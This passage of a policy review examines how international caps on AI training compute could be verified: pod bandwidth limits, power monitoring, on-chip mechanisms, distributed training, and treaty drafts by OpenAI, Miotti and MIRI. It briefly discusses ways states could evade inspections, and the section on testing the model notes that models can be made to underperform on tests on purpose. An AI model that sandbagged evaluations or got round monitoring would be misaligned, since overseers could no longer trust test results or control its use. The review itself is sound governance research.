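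The effect of a bandwidth limit depends on where regulators set it. One proposal that arose from the Commerce Department's consultation would keep communication outside the pod below one gigabyte per second. If that limit applied to each of the pod's 128 chips separately, the pod could send its two terabytes in 16 seconds, and the run would slow by less than 4%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published an analysis of which limits would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate large computations.

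Tight limits could also prevent a pod from serving images and video, which take far more data than text. Pods of a fixed size become more powerful with each generation of chips, so a pod of chips ten times as fast as the H100 would need two and a half years instead of 25. Developers may find ways to train with much less communication, which would weaken the whole approach.

Inspectors could measure power use instead. Training a model and serving customers draw power in different patterns, and the *Hardware-Level Governance* taxonomy cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model on a cooperative computing cluster. Someone trying to cheat might be able to make training look like serving customers by running it 20% less efficiently, which would add 18 days to a three-month run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors see the code briefly,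 record the power use of an approved workload, and afterwards check only that new readings match it. The state would have to repeat this whenever its software changed much.

Whichever methods inspectors choose, they would then have to add up the results, which is called compute accounting. The operator has to show that the unverified chip time is too short for a violation. A site with 50,000 H100s can perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at full speed, so inspectors would have to account for about three-quarters of that to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cheat could spread the same run over a longer period, and to rule it out over a year, inspectors would have to account for 94% of the site's capacity.

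Even honest developers may not have records that precise. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the work would be missing from the accounts even though nobody had cheated. Pods avoid this problem because nobody needs to account for the time of chips that cannot take part in a large run.

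### Testing the model itself

A compute cap uses the size of a training run as a rough sign of danger, and governments may also want to test the finished model. The tester must then be sure that the tested model is the one the developer uses. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, a trusted execution environment would record a hash of the model's weights and code during the test and again in use, and the tester would compare the two hashes. On the H100, this worked for only one chip at a time, while a leading model may need dozens.

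Until the hardware improves, inspectors could watch the developer run its own tests, or both sides could run the model in a data centre they trust. The state would have to give foreigners close access to its best systems, and the results might still mislead them. A developer could make its model perform badly on purpose, and testers may not know how to bring out everything the model can do. More access helps to show which model is being tested but does not improve the tests.

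The table gives some of Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to set up. The authors call them rough.

| Method | What a state would have to accept | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count declared chips | Foreign visitors in its data centres | Under 1 year |
| Bandwidth limits between pods | Inspection of cables and permanent cameras | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and exits | Permanent checks on equipment moving in and out | Under 2 years |
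| Power readings compared with an approved workload | Temporary access to its code | Under 2 years |
| Timed replies from chips | Chips with well-protected keys that answer foreign servers | 2–4 years |
| Matching a tested model to the one in use | Running its models in trusted execution environments | 1–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared run | Full training records, loaded into a data centre both sides trust | 1–5 years |
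| Guarantee processors | New hardware attached to its chips | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart's report does not cover enforcement. Of the methods in the table, only the pods and the guarantee processors would help stop a training run that exceeded the cap. The rest would help other governments detect it.

### Six layers, and how much each can bear

Baker returned to verification in July 2025 with four co-authors, including Kulp and Lennart Heim from the RAND study. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on interviews with 18 experts and examines how to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would need to know that a state's declared work is genuine and permitted, that its known data centres are doing nothing else, and that it has no hidden chips. Baker and his co-authors propose six largely independent ways to establish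 this.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
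| Analog sensors | Meters measure signals such as power use, and trusted machines check that the declared work is real and adds up | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems, and the checks probably need separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations privately, with protection and rewards | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
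| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and his co-authors think that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weak points. This is more hopeful than Scher and Thiergart's conclusion about most individual methods, but the equipment does not exist yet. The three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress on many problems. For example, someone has to design the taps and write software that can tell from the traffic between chips whether a cluster did only the work its owner declared. The co-authors also want skilled attackers to test every proposal.

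The three layers that rely on people are available sooner, and Scher and Thiergart agree that they will probably be essential if states need verification soon. Only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to help build frontier AI or the chips behind it, so inspectors could also check whether any of them have gone missing to work on a secret project. But these layers are not fully independent, because a government that staffed a secret site with a few loyal people and kept them away from foreigners would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. It would probably also make the site harder for spies to enter.

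*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concluded that states could verify what happens in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its approach relied on specialised devices and a data centre that both sides had checked. Estimates like this one are for how long the work would take once someone funds it, and don't predict when that will happen.

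### Two years later

Scher and Thiergart expected a guarantee processor fitted beside existing chips to take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture in quantity. If work had started at once, a design could have been ready by November 2026. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated twenty mechanisms in April 2026 and put guarantee processors among those without a working prototype, along with chips that meter their own FLOP, proofs of how a model was trained and built-in off-switches. It rated multi-party approval lower, as a concept with no clear route to a product. Physical inspection, cloud companies' records, power monitoring and export controls were ready to use.

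The taxonomy's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Its ratings are conservative, since the author took the lower one whenever sources disagreed. They also cover only published work, so a company or intelligence service may be further ahead. Still, the ratings fit what researchers have demonstrated in public. Liu and Sharma checked training with software running on two H100 chips whose owners had no reason to cheat. There is no public record of one state's inspectors checking the AI chips in another's data centre.

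Designs did become more detailed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) builds on the same group's earlier proposal for a licence in the chip's firmware. The group considered this the fastest kind of licence to deploy, but vulnerable to a skilled attack on a single weak point. The new design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block checks separately for a valid licence and disables the circuit it controls if it finds none. According to the taxonomy, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion, but blocks this small are unlikely to have enough room for defences against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

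A state with a specialised laboratory could cut into a chip and alter individual blocks, though repeating this on thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. The taxonomy ranks sabotage at the factory as a more serious threat, because a hidden flaw in the design would appear in every chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways of checking that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or production. It finds that none gives enough protection alone and recommends combining several.

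### The price of access

With on-chip technology, inspectors would need to see less, but each side would have to trust the other's hardware. China would have to believe that American chips contained no hidden switch, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's. Devices that both sides design and examine together might solve this trust problem, which is one advantage of network taps and guarantee processors over features built into the AI chip.

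Another objection to remote licences is that a country buying the chips would see foreigners gaining power over its computers. That power would go beyond the IAEA's, which can inspect a reactor but cannot switch it off. CNAS saw it as an advantage that only a few allied countries would have to agree before every cutting-edge chip carried the necessary features. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require the consent of several governments, but the *Hardware-Level Governance* taxonomy found that nobody had worked out such an arrangement in detail.

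Companies may accept hardware checks more readily than governments would, if the checks also protect the companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that a feature controlling which chips can connect could also prevent theft of model weights. But companies have reason to be wary. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted as a security measure and that contained a back door for officials.

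CNAS estimates that firms would need up to four years to develop secure chips, and that the chips would need about four more to become widespread. If firms started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between 2032 and 2034. Even then, the scheme would not cover older chips, and a government that kept 1% of today's stock running could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.3 days at full speed.

An agreement in 2027 would therefore have to rely on people, cameras and cables. Reading code would give inspectors the most certainty, but governments would resist it the most. Pods are the better choice, because inspectors would see the wiring but learn little about the models. A state could also accept pods at some sites first, as Baker recommended for any new system.

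Pods would also give other governments some warning. To break the agreement, a state would have to expel the inspectors or rewire its data centres in front of the cameras before it could start a large run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take three months on 13,000 H100s at full speed, long enough for other governments to respond, but about 20 hours on a cluster equal to 1.4 million H100s.

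## What if dangerous training stops needing one large cluster?

Pods, chip samples and searches for hidden buildings all depend on the most dangerous models coming from very large training runs on specialised chips. If a developer could build such a model with a small run, or across many small sites, inspectors could follow the whole plan correctly and still miss it.

Shavit wrote in 2023 that his proposed verification system was useful only while the most advanced models needed large-scale training, and that people in the field disagreed intensely about how long this would last. He had reason to expect it to continue, because AI companies were still spending more on compute and general methods that use more computation had usually worked best in the long run. He also assumed that developers would go on needing data-centre chips, because an H100 could exchange data with neighbouring chips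 about 14 times as fast as a top gaming card could. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that better algorithms, better hardware and small specialised models could make controls on computing power less effective.

### Fewer FLOP for the same result

Training a given model gets cheaper when chips perform more FLOP per dollar or when better methods need fewer FLOP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that FLOP per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. From 2012 to 2022, the compute needed to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test halved every nine months. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people can afford a run of a given size as chips get cheaper, and better methods also let everyone train more capable models without exceeding the cap.

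*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality to a third of the previous year's amount. The estimate covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

A direct experiment gives a lower figure. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected the publicly known model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a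 year. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100,000 times larger than the largest of these. Patel and Han think their data gains might matter less for big models, while many design improvements mattered mainly because they made bigger runs possible.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why companies' own estimates of algorithmic progress may be too high for judging a cap. A company probably estimates how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match its new model. But the new model also used more compute, and some methods work better in larger runs. In Davidson's invented example, the usual calculation gives a threefold gain, while the gain at last year's compute is 2.5-fold. The lower figure is the one that applies under a cap, because a cap holds compute fixed.

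OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so a lower number means better predictions.

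Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct next fragment therefore rose by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

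A treaty drafter can't tell from the chart how fast a compute cap is losing force, because it plots loss against dates without giving FLOP, and loss also falls when a company trains with more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes the jump to OpenAI catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this. If gw is right, the jump will not repeat. If better methods caused it and the pace lasts, the estimate of threefold a year is probably too low. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

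### Training spread over many sites

A family of methods called DiLoCo lets chips at different sites train a model without exchanging results at every step. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights changed. The sites average the changes and continue training. The copies diverge between exchanges and compression loses some detail, so some compute is wasted.

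The largest published decentralised training run produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers compressed the data exchanged during training 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. GPT-4 took about 44 times as much compute, and the largest runs of late 2026 probably take several thousand times as much. Decentralised training is therefore far behind the frontier, but Covenant-72B already used about half the compute that a 10²⁴ FLOP cap would allow.

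*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulates much larger runs and finds that, at ordinary broadband speeds, a distributed run costs about three times as much as one in a single cluster. The paper concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold using clusters too small for any proposed reporting rule to cover. The simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, so its figures for the biggest runs are rough, but the paper's main conclusion does not depend on the exact figures.

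Distributed training weakens random sampling less than it weakens the other methods, because inspectors choose chips from a list whether or not the chips share a building. Shavit says his scheme covers a run split across several data centres, so long as each uses monitored chips. If a distributed run also needs three times as many chips, inspectors are about three times as likely to pick one of them. A registry becomes more useful for the same reason. The institute's simulation paper recommends combining a registry with whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections, and limits on the computing power and memory that anyone may hold unregistered. It predicts little benefit from monitoring internet traffic.

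Decentralised training would weaken searches for hidden sites most. A 17-megawatt warehouse might show up in satellite images, but the same chips spread across dozens of small offices probably would not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts this, and relies instead on whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip. If training could run on thousands of consumer devices, checks on AI chips would fail too, although a network that large would probably need many accomplices. Shavit's fallback plans for consumer chips were to monitor data centres or regulate the fast switches that connect the chips. Neither plan would work if training needed no data centres or fast switches.

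Pods are also less secure than the earlier example suggested. In that example, they needed 2.3 days to exchange their corrections at each step. Compressing the corrections 146-fold would cut that to about 23 minutes. Inspectors would then have to set the limit much lower, which would interfere with more legitimate work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that even small progress in distributed training could force states to accept very invasive monitoring.

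Yoon et al. call the assumption of centralised training "increasingly fragile" and think that large runs could become less physically visible within a decade. The most sceptical position they report is Mueller's, that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. Mueller's conclusion would follow if ordinary machines could train a frontier model, but they can't yet, so governments have a much smaller set of chips to count, made in a few factories.

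### After pretraining

A rule that covers only a single pretraining run would miss the compute developers use afterwards. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to generate attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages.

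Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. A forum commenter guesses in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* that reinforcement learning used nearly as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5, but this is weak evidence.

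A cap can also count the compute used to generate attempts for training. Inspectors would then have to establish which chips were producing those attempts and which were answering customers, as well as check reinforcement learning records, which is already difficult. Pods would only partly help, because the attempts are mostly text, which passes between pods as easily as customers' answers do. The developer would still have to send each pod the updated weights from time to time, however. No training cap covers the compute used to run a finished model for longer on a question, and developers can use some of that compute in place of extra training.

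Pachocki proposes that AI companies instead agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, with each company promising not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. This would close one gap in a compute cap, because a company that found a better method would reach the loss limit sooner. Its main weakness, which Kaplan (2026) identifies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which expects such a limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, according to Lorica.

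Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from 19 openly published reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same pretraining loss and by 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%, so a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

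States would also find a loss limit harder to verify than a compute cap. Inspectors would have to test the model itself, perhaps with Liang and colleagues' zero-knowledge proofs of prediction quality, which cover only a model that the developer hands over. A developer could make the measured loss worse on purpose. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

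### Small runs that could still do harm

Some dangerous models may need very little training compute of their own. Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, so the small run looks harmless even though training the larger model took enormous compute. Shavit cites Magister and colleagues' *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) as evidence that developers can often produce a narrow capability with little compute.

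Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new material. Training a downloaded model with 70 billion weights on a billion word fragments takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, which one H100 could do in five days at full speed. A cap could count the total compute used along the whole chain of models, as Jia and colleagues' method would allow. This would work for a developer who kept records, but it would not stop someone who already had the weights. Distillation is even harder to count, because the small model can start from fresh weights and contain nothing that inspectors could trace to its teacher.

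Specialised scientific models are the clearest case. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took 10²⁰ FLOP, about one three-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. A single H100 chip could match that total in 28 hours. They warn that similar biological tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that was still a thousand times AlphaFold's compute.

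Sampling chips cannot catch training runs as small as 10²⁰ FLOP, because inspectors would have to check every chip in the world more than six times a day, given the stock of chips in late 2026. Shavit limited his scheme to large runs because he considers policing people's own computers ethically unacceptable. He expects most new dangers to appear first in large general-purpose models, as do Pilz and colleagues. That is a reason to monitor large runs, but small biological models would need separate rules.

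### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Pilz and colleagues give the standard reply. Better methods have an access effect, which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, and a performance effect, which raises the performance a given budget can achieve. If a leading company, a medium-sized firm and an individual each have a fixed budget, better methods will let the company train a model with some dangerous skill first. The firm and eventually the individual can do so later, but by then the company has much better models. Regulators who watch the largest runs will therefore see most new dangers early, leaving time to prepare before a skill spreads. The company's stronger model might, for example, find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

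Pilz and colleagues set out several limits to this reply. On tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, extra compute eventually adds almost nothing and smaller developers catch up. Attack may also be easier than defence, so even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. And the time to prepare disappears if the leading company publishes its model's weights or someone steals them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the worst risks "at least for a time".

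A binding cap would shorten that time further. The leaders are ahead partly because their training runs are much larger than anyone else's, and a cap would limit the size of runs. Under Sastry and colleagues' price assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $520 million, so one of 10²⁴ would cost about $5 million, which many companies could afford. The leaders would still have better methods and more compute for reinforcement learning, but their lead would be smaller.

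How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A government that mainly fears surprises needs to know about the most capable new models in time to test them, so its threshold can rise as the largest runs grow. Reporting rules fit this purpose. A standing cap is usually meant to keep anyone from having a model with a particular ability, such as escaping human control or designing a pathogen. That ability remains dangerous even if more capable models exist, so the threshold has to follow the compute needed for it, which keeps falling. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal fits this reasoning, since he wanted governments to lower the cap as algorithms improved.

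### How quickly a fixed cap loses force

Suppose that in early 2023 governments had capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP to stop anyone from building another model as good as GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. If better methods make each FLOP *g* times as effective every year, then after *n* years a run at the cap is equivalent to 10²⁴ × *g*ⁿ FLOP with 2023 methods. The run matches GPT-4 when *g*ⁿ reaches 21, or *n* = ln 21 / ln *g*. If *g* is 3, this takes 2.8 years, so by late 2025 the cap would no longer have prevented a model as good as GPT-4.

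The table repeats the calculation for slower rates. The last two columns show how far governments would have to lower the cap after three years to keep the original level of protection, and by what factor this would increase inspections if the number of chips stayed the same.

| Yearly gain in methods | Basis | Years until a run at the cap matches GPT-4 | Cap needed after three years (FLOP) | Inspections |
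|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' estimate | 2.8 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 times as many |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han's experiment | 4.8 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 6.7 times as many |
| 1.5-fold | Assumed pace under a strict treaty | 7.5 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 3.4 times as many |

The slowest rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's simulation, which assumes that a strict treaty would also slow research. All three rates cover pretraining only, so gains from reinforcement learning would shorten the intervals. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies, and at that pace the cap would last 16 months.

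Shavit proposed that inspectors could gradually tighten enforcement to catch smaller runs as dangerous training came to need less compute. Under the sampling formula, halving the threshold doubles the number of chips to check. At the end of 2026, catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 3.8 million inspections a year. Catching runs of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would take about 103 million, or six for every AI chip in the world. If the world's computing capacity also kept growing 2.6-fold a year, catching those smaller runs would take 1.8 billion inspections a year after three years.

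Pods would not work at these levels either, because a pod of 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three months and 3.7 × 10²² in just over three days. Operators would have to shrink the pods to a handful of chips, too few to run the largest models. The rules would also reach many more people. A run of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would cost about $190,000 at Sastry and colleagues' prices, so the rules would cover universities and small companies of the kind they wanted governments to leave alone.

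In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They warn that more actors can break an agreement as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls. A cluster would need at least 13,000 H100s to break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP within three months, but only five to break a cap of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in the same time.

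## How did the drafters of compute caps use this research, and which gaps did they admit?

Most of the verification researchers did not propose rules. Sastry and colleagues endorsed no policy, and Baker left open whether states should limit training at all. The drafters of the caps had to settle questions the researchers could leave aside, such as who sends the inspectors and what happens to a state that cheats.

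### From a company statement to a treaty

In the earliest text, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), company co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority like the IAEA but set no cap. The authority would oversee any project above some threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The founders also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grew each year. They thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making such an authority workable. They opposed a halt because it would require something like global surveillance and might still fail.

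*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Tolga Bilge's 2023 blueprint, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 took. The treaty would also create an international commission. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* similarly calls for compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve and a commission to monitor compliance.

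Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) is a complete treaty text. Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, and Bilge then wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan in phases, with Dave Kasten and James Newport. They expect its first set of measures to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. International institutions would then stop rivalry between states from undoing those measures. The plan depends heavily on national regulators being independent of politicians, which would be hard to secure in China. In any country, a national regulator is also a weak check on its own government.

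The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The table compares it with OpenAI's statement and Miotti's treaty.

| | OpenAI, May 2023 | Miotti, November 2023 | MIRI's agreement, November 2025 |
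|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | None | 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹ | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of older models; runs above 10²² need approval |
| Declaration of chips | None, only a general wish to track compute and energy | States report "large concentrations" of hardware, without a stated size | States register every cluster above 16 H100s, or the equivalent, within 120 days |
| Inspection | An authority inspects and audits AI systems | States promise to negotiate a protocol | Continuous checks at every declared site |
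| Search for hidden sites | None | Required, but with no method | Intelligence, whistleblowers, and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country |
| Response to a violation | None | Reports to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or military action |
| Gaps the authors admit | Even global surveillance might not stop superintelligence | The thresholds are imperfect, and the agency does not exist | Small hidden clusters, insecure chips and a lack of political will |

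### What Miotti's treaty leaves open

Article II of Miotti's treaty obliges each state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, by civilians or the military. States must regulate systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, for instance through outside audits and security requirements. The lower limit is so low that a single H100 at full speed would pass it in 12 days.

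The ban on possession and use would be much harder to verify than the ban on training. GPT-4 was already on sale and had been trained with about 21 times the compute limit, and the treaty has no exemption for existing models. Governments would have had to withdraw it and then prove to one another that nobody had kept a copy, which no state can do.

Article I's definition of a FLOP is another difficulty because it counts only 32-bit operations, while developers mostly train with shorter number formats. Read literally, it would exclude a run in 16-bit arithmetic from the cap, and the treaty gives no conversion rate. MIRI's drafters closed this loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

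Article V, on verification, requires each state to report the amount and locations of its large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the treaty does not say how many chips make a concentration large. The reports must allow full verification of the declared sites and the detection of secret ones, but the article gives no method for finding sites that a state leaves out of its report. In the last paragraph, states recognise that independent evaluators need a protocol for investigating inside their borders and promise to negotiate one in good faith.

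Article VI contains a similar promise about the agency that would verify compliance. The treaty would bind its members to the cap from 60 days after a second state ratifies it, but nobody would have the right to enter a data centre to check.

Miotti could cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, since it also left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. But the IAEA was founded in 1957, more than a decade before that treaty, and MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version of its agreement, points out that AI has no such body yet. Under Miotti's proposal, states would have to accept the limit first and then agree on the agency, its powers and its methods for protecting that limit.

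Article III of Miotti's draft treaty calls both thresholds "imperfect proxies" and states that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve. States would therefore meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The treaty sets no voting rule or schedule of reductions. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, the states would have to agree on a large reduction at every meeting. If they decided by consensus, a single government could block it.

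The preamble also expresses support for research to find "privacy-preserving methods of monitoring compliance". By implication, the treaty's members would start without them.

Article IV comes closest to stopping a forbidden training run. It requires every state to prepare and regularly test a plan for halting dangerous training, before it crosses the threshold if possible and immediately afterwards if not. Such a plan could work well against a company, but a government that was itself breaking the treaty would have no reason to use it.

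### What MIRI's agreement adds

MIRI's agreement replaces most of Miotti's promises with procedures. Within 120 days, each state would move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would monitor new chips starting at the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and production would stop at any plant they could not monitor.

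Inspectors would then continuously check what the declared chips were doing. Article VII would let them use cameras, power and network measurements, features built into chips, and re-runs of the work that operators declare. They could also limit the bandwidth between chips to prevent large training runs. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The drafters accept much more intrusion than Shavit wanted. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show officials all its training code and data, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site had both approved the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. The text omits Shavit's weight snapshots and random samples of chips, which would require a huge number of inspectors at a cap this low.

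Miotti would lower the cap as training methods improve, while MIRI's drafters would forbid most research that makes training more efficient, including work on decentralised training and faster AI chips. They say they dislike this measure but see no other way to keep a fixed limit useful. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to follow. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

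A larger gap is that a cluster big enough to break the cap could be too small to find reliably, by the drafters' own estimates. They consider sites with 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They call it unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. At full speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ cap in 12 days, and 100 would reach it in under four months. The drafters hope informers will make up for this gap, and their agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families protection and asylum.

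The exemption for small clusters has a similar weakness. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes cheating impractical. But their limit on further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP, which the same 16 chips would pass in about ten weeks. Someone could download a powerful open model and exceed this limit without owning enough chips to have to declare them.

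Military data centres would have more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors than other data centres. The drafters think governments might otherwise refuse to join, though they admit that other members could find the arrangement unfair. Checks would also be weakest where a government could most easily hide a forbidden training run.

Challenge inspections are for suspicious sites. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each inspection would need the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. In MIRI's alternative version, a 15-member council would approve inspections by majority vote, and neither power could block one alone. That version would catch cheating by a large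 state more reliably, but large states would be less likely to sign it.

### Did the drafters learn from the researchers?

Shavit's and Baker's papers came out before any of these texts, so all the drafters could have used them. Miotti's Article V resembles Baker's summary of how the IAEA works. Baker writes that states must declare the "amount and locations" of their nuclear material, and that inspectors check declared facilities and look for undeclared, or secret, ones. Miotti uses the phrase "amount and locations" about hardware and then refers to "undeclared or secret facilities".

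However, Miotti's reference list contains neither paper. Miotti says the text draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's blueprint, and some of its preamble comes almost directly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker was describing the IAEA's practice, so Baker and Miotti could both have taken the phrases from nuclear inspectors. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that Miotti had read Baker.

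The drafters probably also drew on public figures. Miotti's introduction cites UN Secretary-General António Guterres's support for an AI agency like the IAEA and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's call for an international "humanity defense organization". Both men could take these positions without research on chip inspections. US export controls had also shown since October 2022 that governments could act on AI by controlling chips.

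The treaty also influenced the research. It required states to detect secret facilities without explaining how, and a 2024 review led by Akash Wasil took up that problem, covering ten ways to find unauthorised data centres and training runs. Scholefield and colleagues credit the treaty to Wasil as well as Miotti, although the treaty paper names Miotti alone.

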